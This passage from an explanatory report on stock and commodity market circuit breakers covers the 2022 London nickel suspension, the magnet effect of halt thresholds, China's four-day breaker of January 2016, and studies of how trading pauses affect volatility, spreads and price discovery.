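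The closure did allow time for a rescue, without which the futures market might have collapsed. But the exchange chose four days before anyone knew how much money the rescue would take. The people who made the decision also had much at stake. The Davison committee found that an inside group had treated the stock exchange as "a private club rather than a public utility". The Christian Science Monitor reported that regulators later suspended more than 40 futures traders over unpaid margin calls, including a firm that Li partly owned. A fixed rule would have spared Li any suspicion that his interest in the firm had influenced the closure.

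### London nickel, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's largest market for futures on industrial metals. In early March 2022, the price of its main nickel contract, for delivery in three months, more than tripled in three trading days. Traders who had agreed to sell nickel at lower prices faced huge losses. One of them, China's Tsingshan Holding Group, was buying nickel contracts to reduce its exposure, according to *London Metal Exchange to resume nickel trading on March 16*. Such buying pushes the price up, which adds to the losses of everyone still committed to selling at lower prices.

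On Monday 7 March nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. The LME had automatic price bands that should have slowed the rise, but staff disabled them, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) from the British financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. That morning the clearing house demanded a record $5.1 billion from traders' brokers to cover their losses, and some paid late. Senior managers considered suspending trading but decided to wait.

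The market reopened at 1:00 a.m. on Tuesday under the supervision of a small operations team in Hong Kong. Nobody had told the team about the managers' concerns. The team believed its main job was to let genuine trades through, so when the bands kept rejecting orders, it widened them and then, at 4:49 a.m., switched them off. The price was then $60,000, and by 6:08 it had reached $101,365. A board member who had woken at about 5:30 saw the price on his phone, and at 8:15 the exchange suspended nickel trading. The managers learned only the next day or so that the bands had been off.

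A 15-minute halt would have ended at 8:30, half an hour before the next payments to the clearing house were due. The FCA calculated that at a price of $80,000, the clearing house would have demanded about $20 billion, which was probably more than several brokers could pay. Nothing likely to happen in 15 minutes would have changed that, so there was a strong case for a longer closure.

At 12:15 p.m. the LME went further and announced that it would cancel every nickel trade made since midnight, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The canceled trades were worth an estimated $12 billion. Halts normally leave earlier trades in place, but the LME returned the market to Monday's close. According to the London Metal Exchange's *Nickel Market Update* (2022), this was the last point at which it was confident trading had been orderly.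 Canceling the trades protected brokers from the $20 billion demand and deprived sellers of the high prices they had obtained that morning.

In its *Nickel Suspension Update* (2022), the London Metal Exchange (LME) made reopening depend on two conditions instead of a fixed date. The conditions were safe operating procedures and an analysis of whether traders with opposite positions could cancel them against each other. The LME suggested a price 10 percent above Monday's close for these private settlements. Few traders were interested, particularly on the losing side, and they disagreed about the price. On 14 March the LME dropped the idea and declared both conditions met. The second condition had required only an analysis, so meeting it did not show whether the danger had passed.

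A better sign came from Tsingshan, which announced the same day that its banks had agreed not to demand more money or close its positions. The LME cited this support when it scheduled the restart for 16 March. The exchange still had little information about privately negotiated nickel contracts, which the FCA later identified as the largest driver of the price swings, so when it reopened the market, it began requiring brokers to report large private positions every day.

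To restart trading gradually, the LME opened later in the morning than usual, postponed deliveries and limited daily price moves to 5 percent. The limits were meant to keep each day's margin calls manageable. Nickel opened at the lower limit of $45,590, but a system error let a few trades through below it (London Metal Exchange, *Nickel Trading Update*, 2022). Electronic trading stopped within a minute. It resumed at 2:00 p.m., with very few trades (Desai, Shabalala and Onstad, *LME nickel trading halted in chaotic market resumption*, 2022).

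The next day the exchange widened the limit to 8 percent, and the price reached the new lower limit within 45 minutes of the opening. It fell to the limit again on the following two trading days. Reuters' *London nickel trading shows signs of recovery after two weeks of chaos* (2022) reported that 22 March was the first day nickel traded without reaching its lower limit. By then the price had dropped as low as $27,020, about 44 percent below the close on 7 March.

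When a price is stuck at its lower limit, owners can sell only if a buyer will pay more than that buyer thinks the metal is worth. Many funds could not exit their positions after nickel trading restarted, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The market had officially reopened after eight days, but these sellers were shut out for closer to two weeks. Narrow limits reduced the risk of sudden defaults by making the price take several days to reach a level at which people would trade. *LME nickel limps back but tensions are not going away* (Home, 2022) recounts that by 25 March the LME had widened the limit to 15 percent and nickel had also hit its upper limit twice. Trading during Asian hours, when the price had doubled, did not resume until March 2023.

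The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued over the canceled trades, arguing that the exchange had acted unlawfully and seeking a combined $472 million. The High Court rejected their claims in November 2023. It accepted the exchange's position that consulting traders first would not have told it anything new, according to Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023).

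Elliott appealed, partly because the LME had been late to disclose its internal procedures for halting trade. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 7 October 2024 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses*, 2024). The two rulings give British exchanges considerable freedom to improvise in a crisis, which helps when no rule fits but makes it harder for traders to know whether their trades will stand.

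In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, its first penalty against an exchange of this kind. It criticized the exchange for failing to train staff to recognize a disorderly market and for having no written policy on switching off the price bands. The FCA examined only the period up to 8:15 a.m. on 8 March 2022, when the suspension began, so the fine was for letting the price run out of control, not for closing the market or canceling the trades.

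## Selling ahead of a halt: the magnet effect

Traders can react to the prospect of a halt, as some apparently did in October 1997 and August 2015. A known halt threshold tends to draw prices toward it because traders act before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. If it is strong, a circuit breaker causes some halts that would not otherwise have happened.

### Trading early to avoid being locked in

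Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) gave the standard explanation of the magnet effect. In his model, some traders must buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, such as raising cash. They normally split their orders between two trading periods because large orders move the price, but when a halt looks likely, they trade early instead.

Suppose a fund must sell 1,000 shares today. If it sells them all in the morning, it loses $100 by pushing the price down. If it sells 500 in the morning and 500 in the afternoon, it loses $25 each time. But if it waits to sell the second 500 and trading stops before the afternoon, it will miss a payment, which would cost it $425.

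With a 5 percent chance of a halt, the expected cost of splitting the order is $70, so the fund splits it. With a 20 percent chance, the expected cost is $130, so the fund sells everything in the morning. The fund switches when the chance of a halt passes 12.5 percent.

The extra 500 shares then push the morning price closer to the threshold. That makes a halt more likely, so some other funds pass their own switching points and sell early too. The price falls because funds are selling earlier, when there are too few buyers to absorb the sales, and not because anyone has learned something new about the company.

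Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two linked markets, one large and one smaller and less liquid. In this version, some traders leave the large market for the small one before the halt. Prices become steadier in the large market and more variable in the small one, so someone who watched only the large market could miss part of the effect.

Traders can also rush to sell when there is no circuit breaker. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compared this to a bank run. Traders who fear a shock later in the day may try to sell before others do, and a halt can contain that kind of run. In the paper's model, the best design depends on whether the shock has already happened or is only feared.

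### An optimist and a pessimist

The traders in Subrahmanyam's model have to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) finds a magnet effect even when investors can choose whether to trade, everyone has the same information, and trading normally works perfectly.

Their model has two kinds of investor. The optimist is right about how fast the stock's underlying value will grow, while the pessimist expects growth to be 2 percentage points a day lower. In the main version, the optimist starts the day with 90 percent of all wealth, and the underlying value has a volatility of 3 percent a day. If the price drops 5 percent from the opening, the market closes for the rest of the day.

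Because the optimist likes the stock more, he borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares. Suppose he has $100 of his own, borrows another $100, and buys $200 of stock. While the market is open, the loan is fairly safe because he can sell some shares and repay part of it whenever the price drops. Once the market closes, he can't sell, and if the stock loses more than half its value before the end of the day, he can't repay the loan.

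In the model, the stock's value can fall by any amount during the closure, and the investors will not accept any chance of losing everything. The optimist must therefore repay all his debt by the time trading stops. The pessimist must also close any short position (a bet on falling prices), because it could lose him more than he owns. Each investor ends up with all his wealth in the stock, and neither borrows nor lends.

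This gives the pessimist control of the price. In an open market, the price S is an average of the optimist's valuation A and the pessimist's valuation B, weighted by their shares of total wealth, a and b:

1/S = a/A + b/B

When the market closes, the average no longer applies:

S = the lower of A and B

The pessimist now has to put all his wealth into the stock, and he will do that only at his own valuation. Suppose the optimist values the stock at $100.00, the pessimist values it at $98.50, and the optimist has 80 percent of the wealth. The open-market price is about $99.70. At the moment of closure, the price has to be 1.2 percent lower, at $98.50, although neither investor has changed his valuation.

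Both investors can foresee this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist starts to sell so that he won't have to sell everything at the last moment, and the price falls early toward the pessimist's valuation. Chen and colleagues calculated that, a quarter of the way through the day, the breaker lowered the price by as much as 1.2 percent. Volatility at the threshold reached 6 percent a day, compared with little more than 3 percent without a breaker, so bad news that reduced the underlying value by 0.1 percent reduced the price by about 0.2 percent.

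Higher volatility makes a price more likely to reach the trigger. Suppose a price is 1 percent above the threshold and equally likely to move up or down. In the next 30 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour session, it has about a 23 percent chance of touching the threshold if its volatility is 3 percent a day, and about a 47 percent chance if its volatility is 5 percent. A price very close to the threshold will almost certainly touch it at either volatility, so the breaker makes the most difference when the price is a little farther away.

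In the model, the breaker made it less common for a day's highest and lowest prices to differ by more than 6.5 percent, which could spare some investors from forced sales. But differences of 4.5 to 6.5 percent became more common. Moving the threshold closer narrowed the daily range further and made prices more volatile within it.

### What the model depends on

The model assumes that a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. Investors fear a closure more the longer they expect to be locked in, so the model's peak volatility fell from 6 percent early in the day to 4.5 percent three quarters of the way through. Most real halts last about 15 minutes, so they should have a weaker magnet effect than the model's.

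The assumption that the stock can lose any amount during the closure matters even more. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the price moves in 500 small steps, so the stock can fall by at most about half in a day. Optimists can then keep some of their loans through the closure. When they began with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, the breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility. When they began with 90 percent, it raised prices and lowered volatility, because they could own the whole market with only modest borrowing and the price reflected their valuation instead of the pessimists'.

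The figures of 1.2 and 6 percent are also based on a 90 percent share. They illustrate how the mechanism works but are poor estimates of the size of its effect in a real market.

The model also leaves out panic and missing information, the problems halts are supposed to solve, so its results were bound to show more costs than benefits. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), however, concludes that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. A breaker harms those who trade to share risk, but helps when much of the trading is irrational speculation that a halt would interrupt.

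### China's four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland Chinese companies, had fallen 45 percent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) held a two-week public consultation on a breaker that September and announced the final rule on 4 December, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

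If the CSI 300 rose or fell 5 percent from its previous close, trading in shares and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, the market would close for the day. The index hit both triggers on the first trading day under the rule, Monday 4 January, and again on Thursday.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
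| Halt ends | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The Chinese market opens at 9:30, so on 7 January investors could trade for less than a quarter of an hour in total.

After the first day, the CSRC defended the breaker and said the market needed time to adapt (Shine, *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*). It suspended the rule on Thursday evening, after four trading days. By then share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016). A CSRC spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Analysts and investors thought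 the triggers were too low and too close together.

The first trigger was low for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 fell more than 5 percent on both June 19 and June 26, 2015, so the rule would have stopped trading twice in about a week.

To show roughly how much the spacing between thresholds mattered, the table below estimates how often a first halt would lead to a second on the same day. It uses two figures from Jian and colleagues, who found that the standard deviation of one-minute price movements in CSI 300 futures was 0.08 percent in the last ten trading days of December and 0.18 percent over the four days of the breaker, excluding everything after the first halts. The estimates assume that the index reopens exactly at the first trigger with 213 minutes of trading left, as there were on 7 January, that it drifts neither up nor down, and that nobody reacts to the next threshold.

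| Rule | First two triggers | Chance of a second halt, December volatility | Chance of a second halt, January volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 6% | 42% |
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% and 7.1% | 1% | 30% |
| United States, current rule | 7% and 13% | almost zero | 1% |

China's 5% and 7% thresholds were so close together that, at the volatility of January 2016, many 15-minute halts would have led to full-day closures even without a magnet effect. The United States had made nearly the same mistake in 1997.

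Ordinary volatility doesn't explain the speed of China's second falls, though. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a 5 percent fall reaching 7 percent within six minutes is far below one in 100,000. Extreme moves are more common in real markets than this calculation assumes, but something else probably also sped up the falls.

Fear of the second trigger is the obvious explanation for the selling when trading resumed, but sell orders from people who had been unable to trade during the halt would have had the same effect, and the timings can't separate the two. The 15-minute halt had given shareholders time to work out that a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell that week had a good reason to do it in the first minute.

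Investors had another reason to sell quickly. After the mid-2015 crash, the government had banned shareholders with more than 5 percent of a company from selling for six months, and the ban would expire on Friday 8 January. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of stock, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Anyone who believed this would have wanted to sell before Friday, with or without a circuit breaker. The approaching deadline therefore weakens Jian and colleagues' case for blaming the breaker, although they wrote that there was no major economic news during the four days.

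### Tests in real markets

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical tests, 21 of which found a magnet effect. The positive results come mostly from stock markets, including those of Taiwan, Turkey and Egypt, while three of the five tests on futures found no effect.

These totals are weak evidence about market-wide halts, which only three of the tests examined. Most of the rest concern daily price limits on single stocks. People can keep trading within a price limit, so they have less reason to fear being locked in. The yes-or-no format also hides some ambiguity. The survey counts a 2019 study of Malaysian stocks as positive, but elsewhere cites it as evidence that limits mildly repel prices.

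Even tests in the same country disagree. Of the nine Chinese tests on the list, four found a magnet effect and five did not. Two of the nine studied the 2016 breaker and reached opposite conclusions. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that limits calmed trading as prices approached them. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) reports that other researchers found a pull toward the upper limit but a weak pull, or none, toward the lower limit. If fear of being trapped in a falling stock were the main cause, the lower limit should have the stronger pull.

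The most detailed figures for a market-wide halt come from Jian and colleagues, who studied 624 one-minute intervals of CSI 300 futures trading from the four days the breaker was in force. They looked for three signs of attraction as the index neared the 5 percent trigger. The first was a greater chance that the price would fall in the next minute, but even very close to the trigger that chance was about 50 percent. The second was higher ordinary volatility, which they did not find either.

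The third was sudden price jumps, and these did become more common. For each percentage point that the index moved toward the trigger, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was 1.6 percent. Trading volume also rose near the trigger, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. This fits Subrahmanyam's account, in which impatient traders cause the trouble, better than one in which buyers withdraw.

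But 1.6 percent of 624 minutes is only ten jumps. To check whether any large fall would produce the same pattern, Jian and colleagues repeated the test on days in June 2015 when the index fell just as far without a breaker. The link between jumps and the imaginary trigger was weaker and not statistically significant, which they took as evidence that the breaker was responsible. For futures on another index, the SSE 50, the estimated link was stronger in June than in January, though neither estimate was significant. The comparison offers only modest support for a magnet effect.

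In the United States, Chen and colleagues tested their model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market fell toward the nearest trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, according to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. These results match the model. An advantage of the method is that it uses the many days when the market moved toward a trigger without reaching it.

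Tests on single stocks give less support to the magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges, and Sifat and Mohamad list its result as negative. They also describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak of the 2,000 largest US stocks around the introduction of single-stock breakers in 2010. The study compared stocks that had breakers with stocks that did not yet have them, and found signs that well-informed traders held back near the threshold to avoid setting off a pause. Holding back would push prices away from the threshold.

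### Momentum or attraction

A falling market often keeps falling for reasons unrelated to halts. Bad news may arrive in stages, lenders may demand more money from investors who have borrowed, and some computer programs sell because prices have dropped. Volatility also tends to stay high once it has risen. When a market is down 6 percent, a rush of selling may come from traders trying to get out before a halt at 7 percent or from these other causes, and it looks the same to researchers either way.

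The US results have this problem because the triggers are fixed percentages below the previous close, so distance to the first trigger is almost the same measurement as the size of the day's fall. A sharper test would compare equal falls just before and just after 3:25 p.m., when the first two triggers switch off and only the 20 percent trigger remains. If the magnet effect matters, a market that is down 6 percent should become calmer just after 3:25. Such days are rare, though, and trading near the close is unusual in other ways.

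Laboratory markets avoid the problem because the experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt rule. Subrahmanyam argued that the threat of a halt speeds up trading and distorts prices. In the experiment by Ackert and colleagues, it sped up trading but did not distort prices. However, their markets had only eight traders, which may be too few to produce a stampede.

The tests are good evidence that people hurry their trades when they expect to be locked in. It is still uncertain whether this usually moves prices enough to trigger a halt, and the clearest case, China's, had several causes at once.

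### Designs with a weaker pull

Hui Chen, who co-developed the optimist-and-pessimist model, told Vereckey that regulators should set thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility. By that standard, China needed wider thresholds than the United States, but it chose narrower ones. A regulator could easily set thresholds too narrow by counting how often past prices would have reached a proposed trigger. If the trigger attracts prices, a count from the years before it existed will underestimate how often prices will reach it, and the error is largest for tight thresholds.

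The distance between thresholds should be checked separately, because the market is already in distress when it approaches the second one. The current US gap of 6 percentage points gives traders who return after a 7 percent halt little immediate reason to fear another. Each level can also trigger only once a day, so after the first halt traders gain nothing by selling before the index returns to 7 percent. The market then has no further halt until the index is down 13 percent, but the 7 percent threshold no longer attracts selling. China's first threshold could also trigger only one halt a day, but this helped little because the second was so close.

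A shorter halt should also weaken the magnet effect. China's rule closed the market for the rest of the day after a fall only slightly larger than the one that triggered a brief pause, while the US rule does so only after a 20 percent fall. If China's rule had instead imposed another 15-minute halt at 7 percent, trading would probably have stopped just as often, but sellers would have had less reason to rush to sell before the halt.

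Another approach is to trigger halts less often by measuring something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also found, in a model, that a price threshold attracts prices, and that a halt triggered by volatility reduces the problem. Chen likewise wants regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly, which would let an orderly market fall a long way without a halt. But traders can watch any published measure. Sifat and Mohamad warn that if exchanges used an index of one-sided trading as the trigger, traders might rush to sell as it neared its limit, making trading even more one-sided.

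Subrahmanyam proposed making halts harder to predict. In *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade*, published a year after his first model, he argued that officials who decide case by case can use more information than a fixed rule does, which should weaken the magnet effect. In 1997 he suggested adding randomness to the decision. For example, an exchange could announce that it will halt trading somewhere between a 6 and an 8 percent fall, and draw the exact figure in secret each morning, so that traders would not know exactly which price to sell ahead of.

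If the halt threshold were random, traders might start selling when the market has fallen 5.5 percent, so randomness may spread the pull toward a halt over a wider range without removing it. It also makes halts harder to plan for. Letting officials decide when to halt may not remove the pull either, because people try to guess what the officials will do, as some sellers reportedly did on the afternoon of 19 October 1987.

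## Measured effects of halts on prices and volatility

Traders may sell early because they expect a halt, and a halt can also change prices after trading resumes. Economists have far more data on the second effect, because exchanges pause single stocks thousands of times a year. They still disagree about whether a pause calms trading, and careful studies of Nasdaq and of the Tokyo Stock Exchange reached opposite conclusions.

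A halt may help a market in some ways and harm it in others. It can change price discovery, which is how quickly and accurately prices come to reflect what traders know. It can also change trading conditions after the restart, mainly volatility and the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer, or the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it). The price move that caused the halt may also partly reverse.

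### Finding a fair comparison

Exchanges stop trading only when prices are already moving violently, so any simple comparison is misleading. Suppose a stock normally moves about 1 percent in half an hour. After bad news, it moves 6 percent in half an hour, and the exchange pauses it. In the half hour after the pause, it moves 3 percent. The pause seems to have tripled volatility if we compare this with a normal half hour, but halved it if we compare it with the half hour before the pause. The news might have caused the same 3 percent move without a pause, in which case the pause had no effect.

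A fair test of a halt's effect would compare how the stock traded with how it would have traded after the same news without the halt. Researchers can't observe the second case, so they look for a substitute.

One way to estimate the effect of pauses is to compare them with similar price moves from before the rule existed. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) studies 195 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010, when the United States introduced automatic single-stock pauses, and June 2014. It compares them with 1,755 sharp moves in the same stocks and the same direction between January 2009 and May 2010, when trading continued through such moves. Average spreads, volumes and volatility were similar in the two periods. But the comparison includes any earlier move of more than 5 percent in five minutes, while the first single-stock breakers required 10 percent, so some of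 the earlier moves probably came from milder shocks.

Another substitute is a near miss, a price move that almost triggers a halt. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) describes a London Stock Exchange study in which the economists James Brugler and Oliver Linton compared halts with moves that came within 1 percentage point of the threshold, such as a 9 percent move when the threshold is 10 percent. The shocks should be similar, although a price that stops at 9 percent may have stopped because the selling was already easing. The method also requires researchers to know the thresholds, and only about half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined publish theirs.

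Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used the Tokyo exchange's rules to make a better comparison. The exchange pauses a stock when its next trade would be too far from a reference price, which at the opening is normally the previous day's close. It sets the limit in yen for each range of stock prices, so the limit as a percentage varies between otherwise similar stocks.

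Suppose the limit is 15 yen for a stock just below 1,000 yen and 30 yen for one just above. A stock that closed at 995 yen pauses after a move of about 1.5 percent, while one that closed at 1,005 yen pauses only after about 3 percent. If the same news would open both stocks 2 percent lower, only the cheaper one pauses. Which side of 1,000 yen a stock closed on has almost nothing to do with the news, so if volatility later differs between many stocks just below 1,000 yen and many just above, the pause probably caused the difference.

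Economists call this an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the thing they want to study. Kasahara and Yamada applied it to the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo exchange from January 2014 to March 2021. Trading paused at 77,528 of the 9:00 a.m. openings in their data, or about 9 percent. The method measures the effects of only those pauses that depended on the rounding in the rulebook. These followed overnight moves of a few percent, and a pause after a crash may work differently.

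The study by Guillaumie and colleagues for ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, had the widest coverage but the weakest comparison. It covered 8,896 halts on 20 exchanges from April to December 2016. Many of these exchanges keep their thresholds secret, so the team could not use near misses as a control group and instead compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it. In the example of the 6 percent move, this method would show volatility halving whatever effect the pause had.

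### Volatility and spreads after reopening

Volatility was about twice as high after the Nasdaq pauses as after the comparison moves, and it stayed higher for around 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for an hour, which also made trading more expensive. The journal version of the paper, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), likewise concluded that pauses "do not 'cool off' markets but cause extra volatility".

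Volatility was also higher in the half hour before the Nasdaq pauses than before the comparison moves. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to the magnet effect. Larger shocks before the pauses could also explain it, and they would then account for part of the extra volatility afterward.

Using the comparison based on yen limits, Kasahara and Yamada estimate that a pause in Tokyo reduced volatility by about 31 percent in the first half hour of trading and by about 10 percent in the half hour that began 90 minutes after the opening. Spreads narrowed by 7.6 basis points, or 0.076 percent of the stock's price. A simple comparison also makes pauses look harmful in Tokyo, because stocks that paused were more volatile afterward than stocks that did not.

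On the European exchanges, volatility was slightly lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before, though not in the first two minutes. Shocks fade by themselves, so the drop is weak evidence that the halts reduced volatility. Spreads are more informative because they should have narrowed as the shock faded, but they were 3.4 basis points wider in the first two minutes and 0.8 basis points wider over ten minutes.

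| | Nasdaq | Tokyo | European exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hautsch and Horvath | Kasahara and Yamada | Guillaumie and colleagues |
| Period | 2010 to 2014 | 2014 to 2021 | 2016 |
| Compared with | similar moves before the rule | stocks with a wider limit | the same stocks before the halt |
| Volatility afterward | about double | 31 percent lower | slightly lower |
| Spreads afterward | about 20 percent wider | narrower | slightly wider |

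The Nasdaq and Tokyo results can both be right because the studies examined different kinds of pauses and measured different effects. Tokyo's limits are tight enough to pause trading in large, heavily traded companies after modest overnight news, when plenty of traders are ready to take the other side. American pauses require a bigger price move and mostly affect smaller companies. Traders in Tokyo already knew that stocks could pause, so Kasahara and Yamada measured the effect of one more pause. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with one that did not, so their estimate includes any change in behavior caused by the rule.

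The Tokyo evidence is stronger for modest moves in large stocks, because its comparison does not rely on two different periods being alike. The Nasdaq study is more relevant to the violent moves that circuit breakers mainly exist to stop, but it is less reliable. Kasahara and Yamada's results also give reason not to assume that pauses would help as much in a crash as they did in Tokyo. Pauses reduced volatility less after overnight falls than after rises, less when the whole market had moved sharply, and less for stocks that had been very volatile the day before.

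The restart rules may explain some of the difference. Tokyo's pauses, which had the better results, have a restart condition but no minimum hold time. A pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price within the limit, and the exchange widens the limit every three minutes until that happens. The median pause at the opening lasted three minutes. American pauses last at least five minutes, even if buyers arrive in the first ten seconds.

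Some halts seem to need more time, especially those for company news. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *NASDAQ Trading Halts*, found that when Nasdaq reopened a stock the same day, after five minutes in which traders could post prices, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When a stock reopened the next day after 90 minutes of posted prices, spreads barely changed and volatility rose much less. They attribute the difference to the extra information traders had received. But the news also had a whole night to spread before the next-day reopenings, so the result doesn't show that 90 minutes of posted prices would have been enough alone.

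### Price discovery during a halt

Researchers can use the orders received by any point in a pause to calculate the price at which the stock would trade if it reopened then. Hautsch and Horvath compared this implied price with the price at which the stock later settled, which they defined as the first price after the pause that held for ten minutes without a trend.

After sharp rises without a pause, prices kept climbing for about four minutes before reaching the level where they settled. With a pause, the implied price reached that level within one minute. After sharp falls, prices settled quickly with or without a pause. So pauses sped up price discovery after rises but had little room to do so after falls, which regulators worry about most. The test excludes 37 of the 195 pauses because those stocks did not settle within an hour.

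Traders seem to have meant the orders they placed during the pauses. They normally cancel more than 80 percent of their limit orders on Nasdaq, but they cancelled only about 70 percent of those placed during a pause. More than half of the orders placed during a pause were still in the book when trading resumed. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that exchanges could shorten pauses without losing much, since most of the useful adjustment happened early.

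In Tokyo, the implied price at 9:00 a.m. predicted the day's closing price less accurately for stocks that paused than for stocks that opened on time. The difference had disappeared by the time the paused stocks opened. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that traders who expect a delay hold their orders back until shortly before the restart. On this evidence, the pause delayed trading by a few minutes and made the opening price neither more nor less accurate.

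Guillaumie and colleagues measured how much of the price adjustment happened during a halt and how much in the trading afterward. They estimated how far the price ten minutes after a halt differed from the price predicted from the earlier trend. The auction that ended the halt accounted for about 34 percent of that difference, compared with 12 percent for scheduled midday auctions, which take place whether or not prices are moving. Most of the adjustment after a halt came once trading had resumed.

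### Reversals

If prices often bounce back after a halt, the original move probably came from an overreaction or a temporary shortage of buyers, and the halt protected people from selling too cheaply. If prices keep moving in the same direction, the halt mostly delayed the move.

In Tokyo, about 14 percent of the average overnight move had reversed by the time a paused stock opened. Toyota, for example, closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020, and the orders waiting at 9:00 the next morning would have opened it at 5,850. The exchange paused the stock and widened its limit three times. Trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, 76 yen higher than it would have at 9:00, so new buy orders had reversed about a sixth of the fall.

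Most of the new limit orders during these pauses went against the price move, and many offered better prices than the implied one. Prices reversed less after bad news. About 16 percent of an average rise reversed, compared with 12 percent of an average fall. These percentages describe only the stocks that paused, and some of the same buyers might have come without a pause.

Price moves after European halts differed by company size. Ten minutes after a halt, large companies' share prices had reversed about a fifth of their move before it. Prices for small and medium-sized companies did not reverse on average, and tended to move slightly further in the same direction. After falls on Nasdaq, implied prices steadied during the pause, dropped again when trading resumed and then drifted back to roughly where they had been when the pause began. Hautsch and Horvath advise caution about the Nasdaq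 averages because price paths varied so much between pauses.

Most of the price move usually remains after a halt, so a designer can't rely on prices to recover. This supports US exchanges' decision to reopen without requiring a recovery.

### Halts in quick succession

A second halt soon after the first is the clearest sign of a failed restart, but most of these results exclude such cases. Hautsch and Horvath dropped pauses that came less than two hours before the next one in the same stock. Kasahara and Yamada dropped openings followed by another pause within half an hour. Guillaumie and colleagues left out halts within ten minutes of each other. These exclusions make sense because a second halt interrupts the trading the researchers wanted to measure, but they mean that the average effects describe restarts that were not quickly followed by another halt.

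The excluded cases are common when markets are under stress. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, Guillaumie and colleagues counted 1,250 halts, of which 658 came within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock. In a separate analysis of that day, they compared the ten minutes before the first halt in a series with the ten minutes after the last, when volatility was 24 basis points lower and spreads were 60 basis points narrower.

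Those improvements are large, but the method almost guarantees them, because the last halt in a series is the one after which trading settled enough to avoid another halt. A better test would start from the first halt and compare how many stocks halted again under different restart rules.

### Effects on other stocks and exchanges

Brugler and Linton found that suspending trading in one stock limited the spread of erratic pricing to others when markets were falling, but had the opposite effect when they were rising. For the suspended stock, a longer auction made trading conditions worse after a fall and had no clear effect after a rise.

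This is a reason not to judge a halt only by its effect on the halted stock. A pause could have a bad effect on that stock and still be worthwhile, because traders in other stocks don't have to react to a price that may be wrong. The Nasdaq data partly fit this idea, since a stock's price moved less closely with the market and its industry after a pause than after the comparison moves. Hautsch and Horvath could not tell whether this was because traders had adjusted their positions or because trading programs had stopped following the stock.

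Many European shares trade on several exchanges, and a halt on the main one does not always stop trading on the others. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the others nearly stopped anyway, which they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. During these halts, average spreads on the other exchanges rose from 40 to 110 basis points, and traders cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed. An investor could still sell, but at a much worse price. The order books on the other exchanges refilled quickly once the main exchange reopened. The American rule that other exchanges must wait for the listing exchange therefore prevents less trading than it might seem to.

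### The evidence from March 2020

Market-wide halts are too rare for most of these methods. The MWCB Working Group counted 16 days between 1962 and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent below its previous close, including the four halt days of March 2020. That leaves 12 earlier days for comparison, spread over half a century in which trading changed greatly.

The group instead compared the four halt days with January 2020, a calm month, and with the other trading days in the turbulent period from 24 February to 1 May. It measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer changed from one second to the next. Volatility was higher on the halt days, but it dropped soon after the reopening auctions and settled at about the level of the other turbulent days. In its conclusions, the group wrote that volatility settled near January levels, but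 its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded products.

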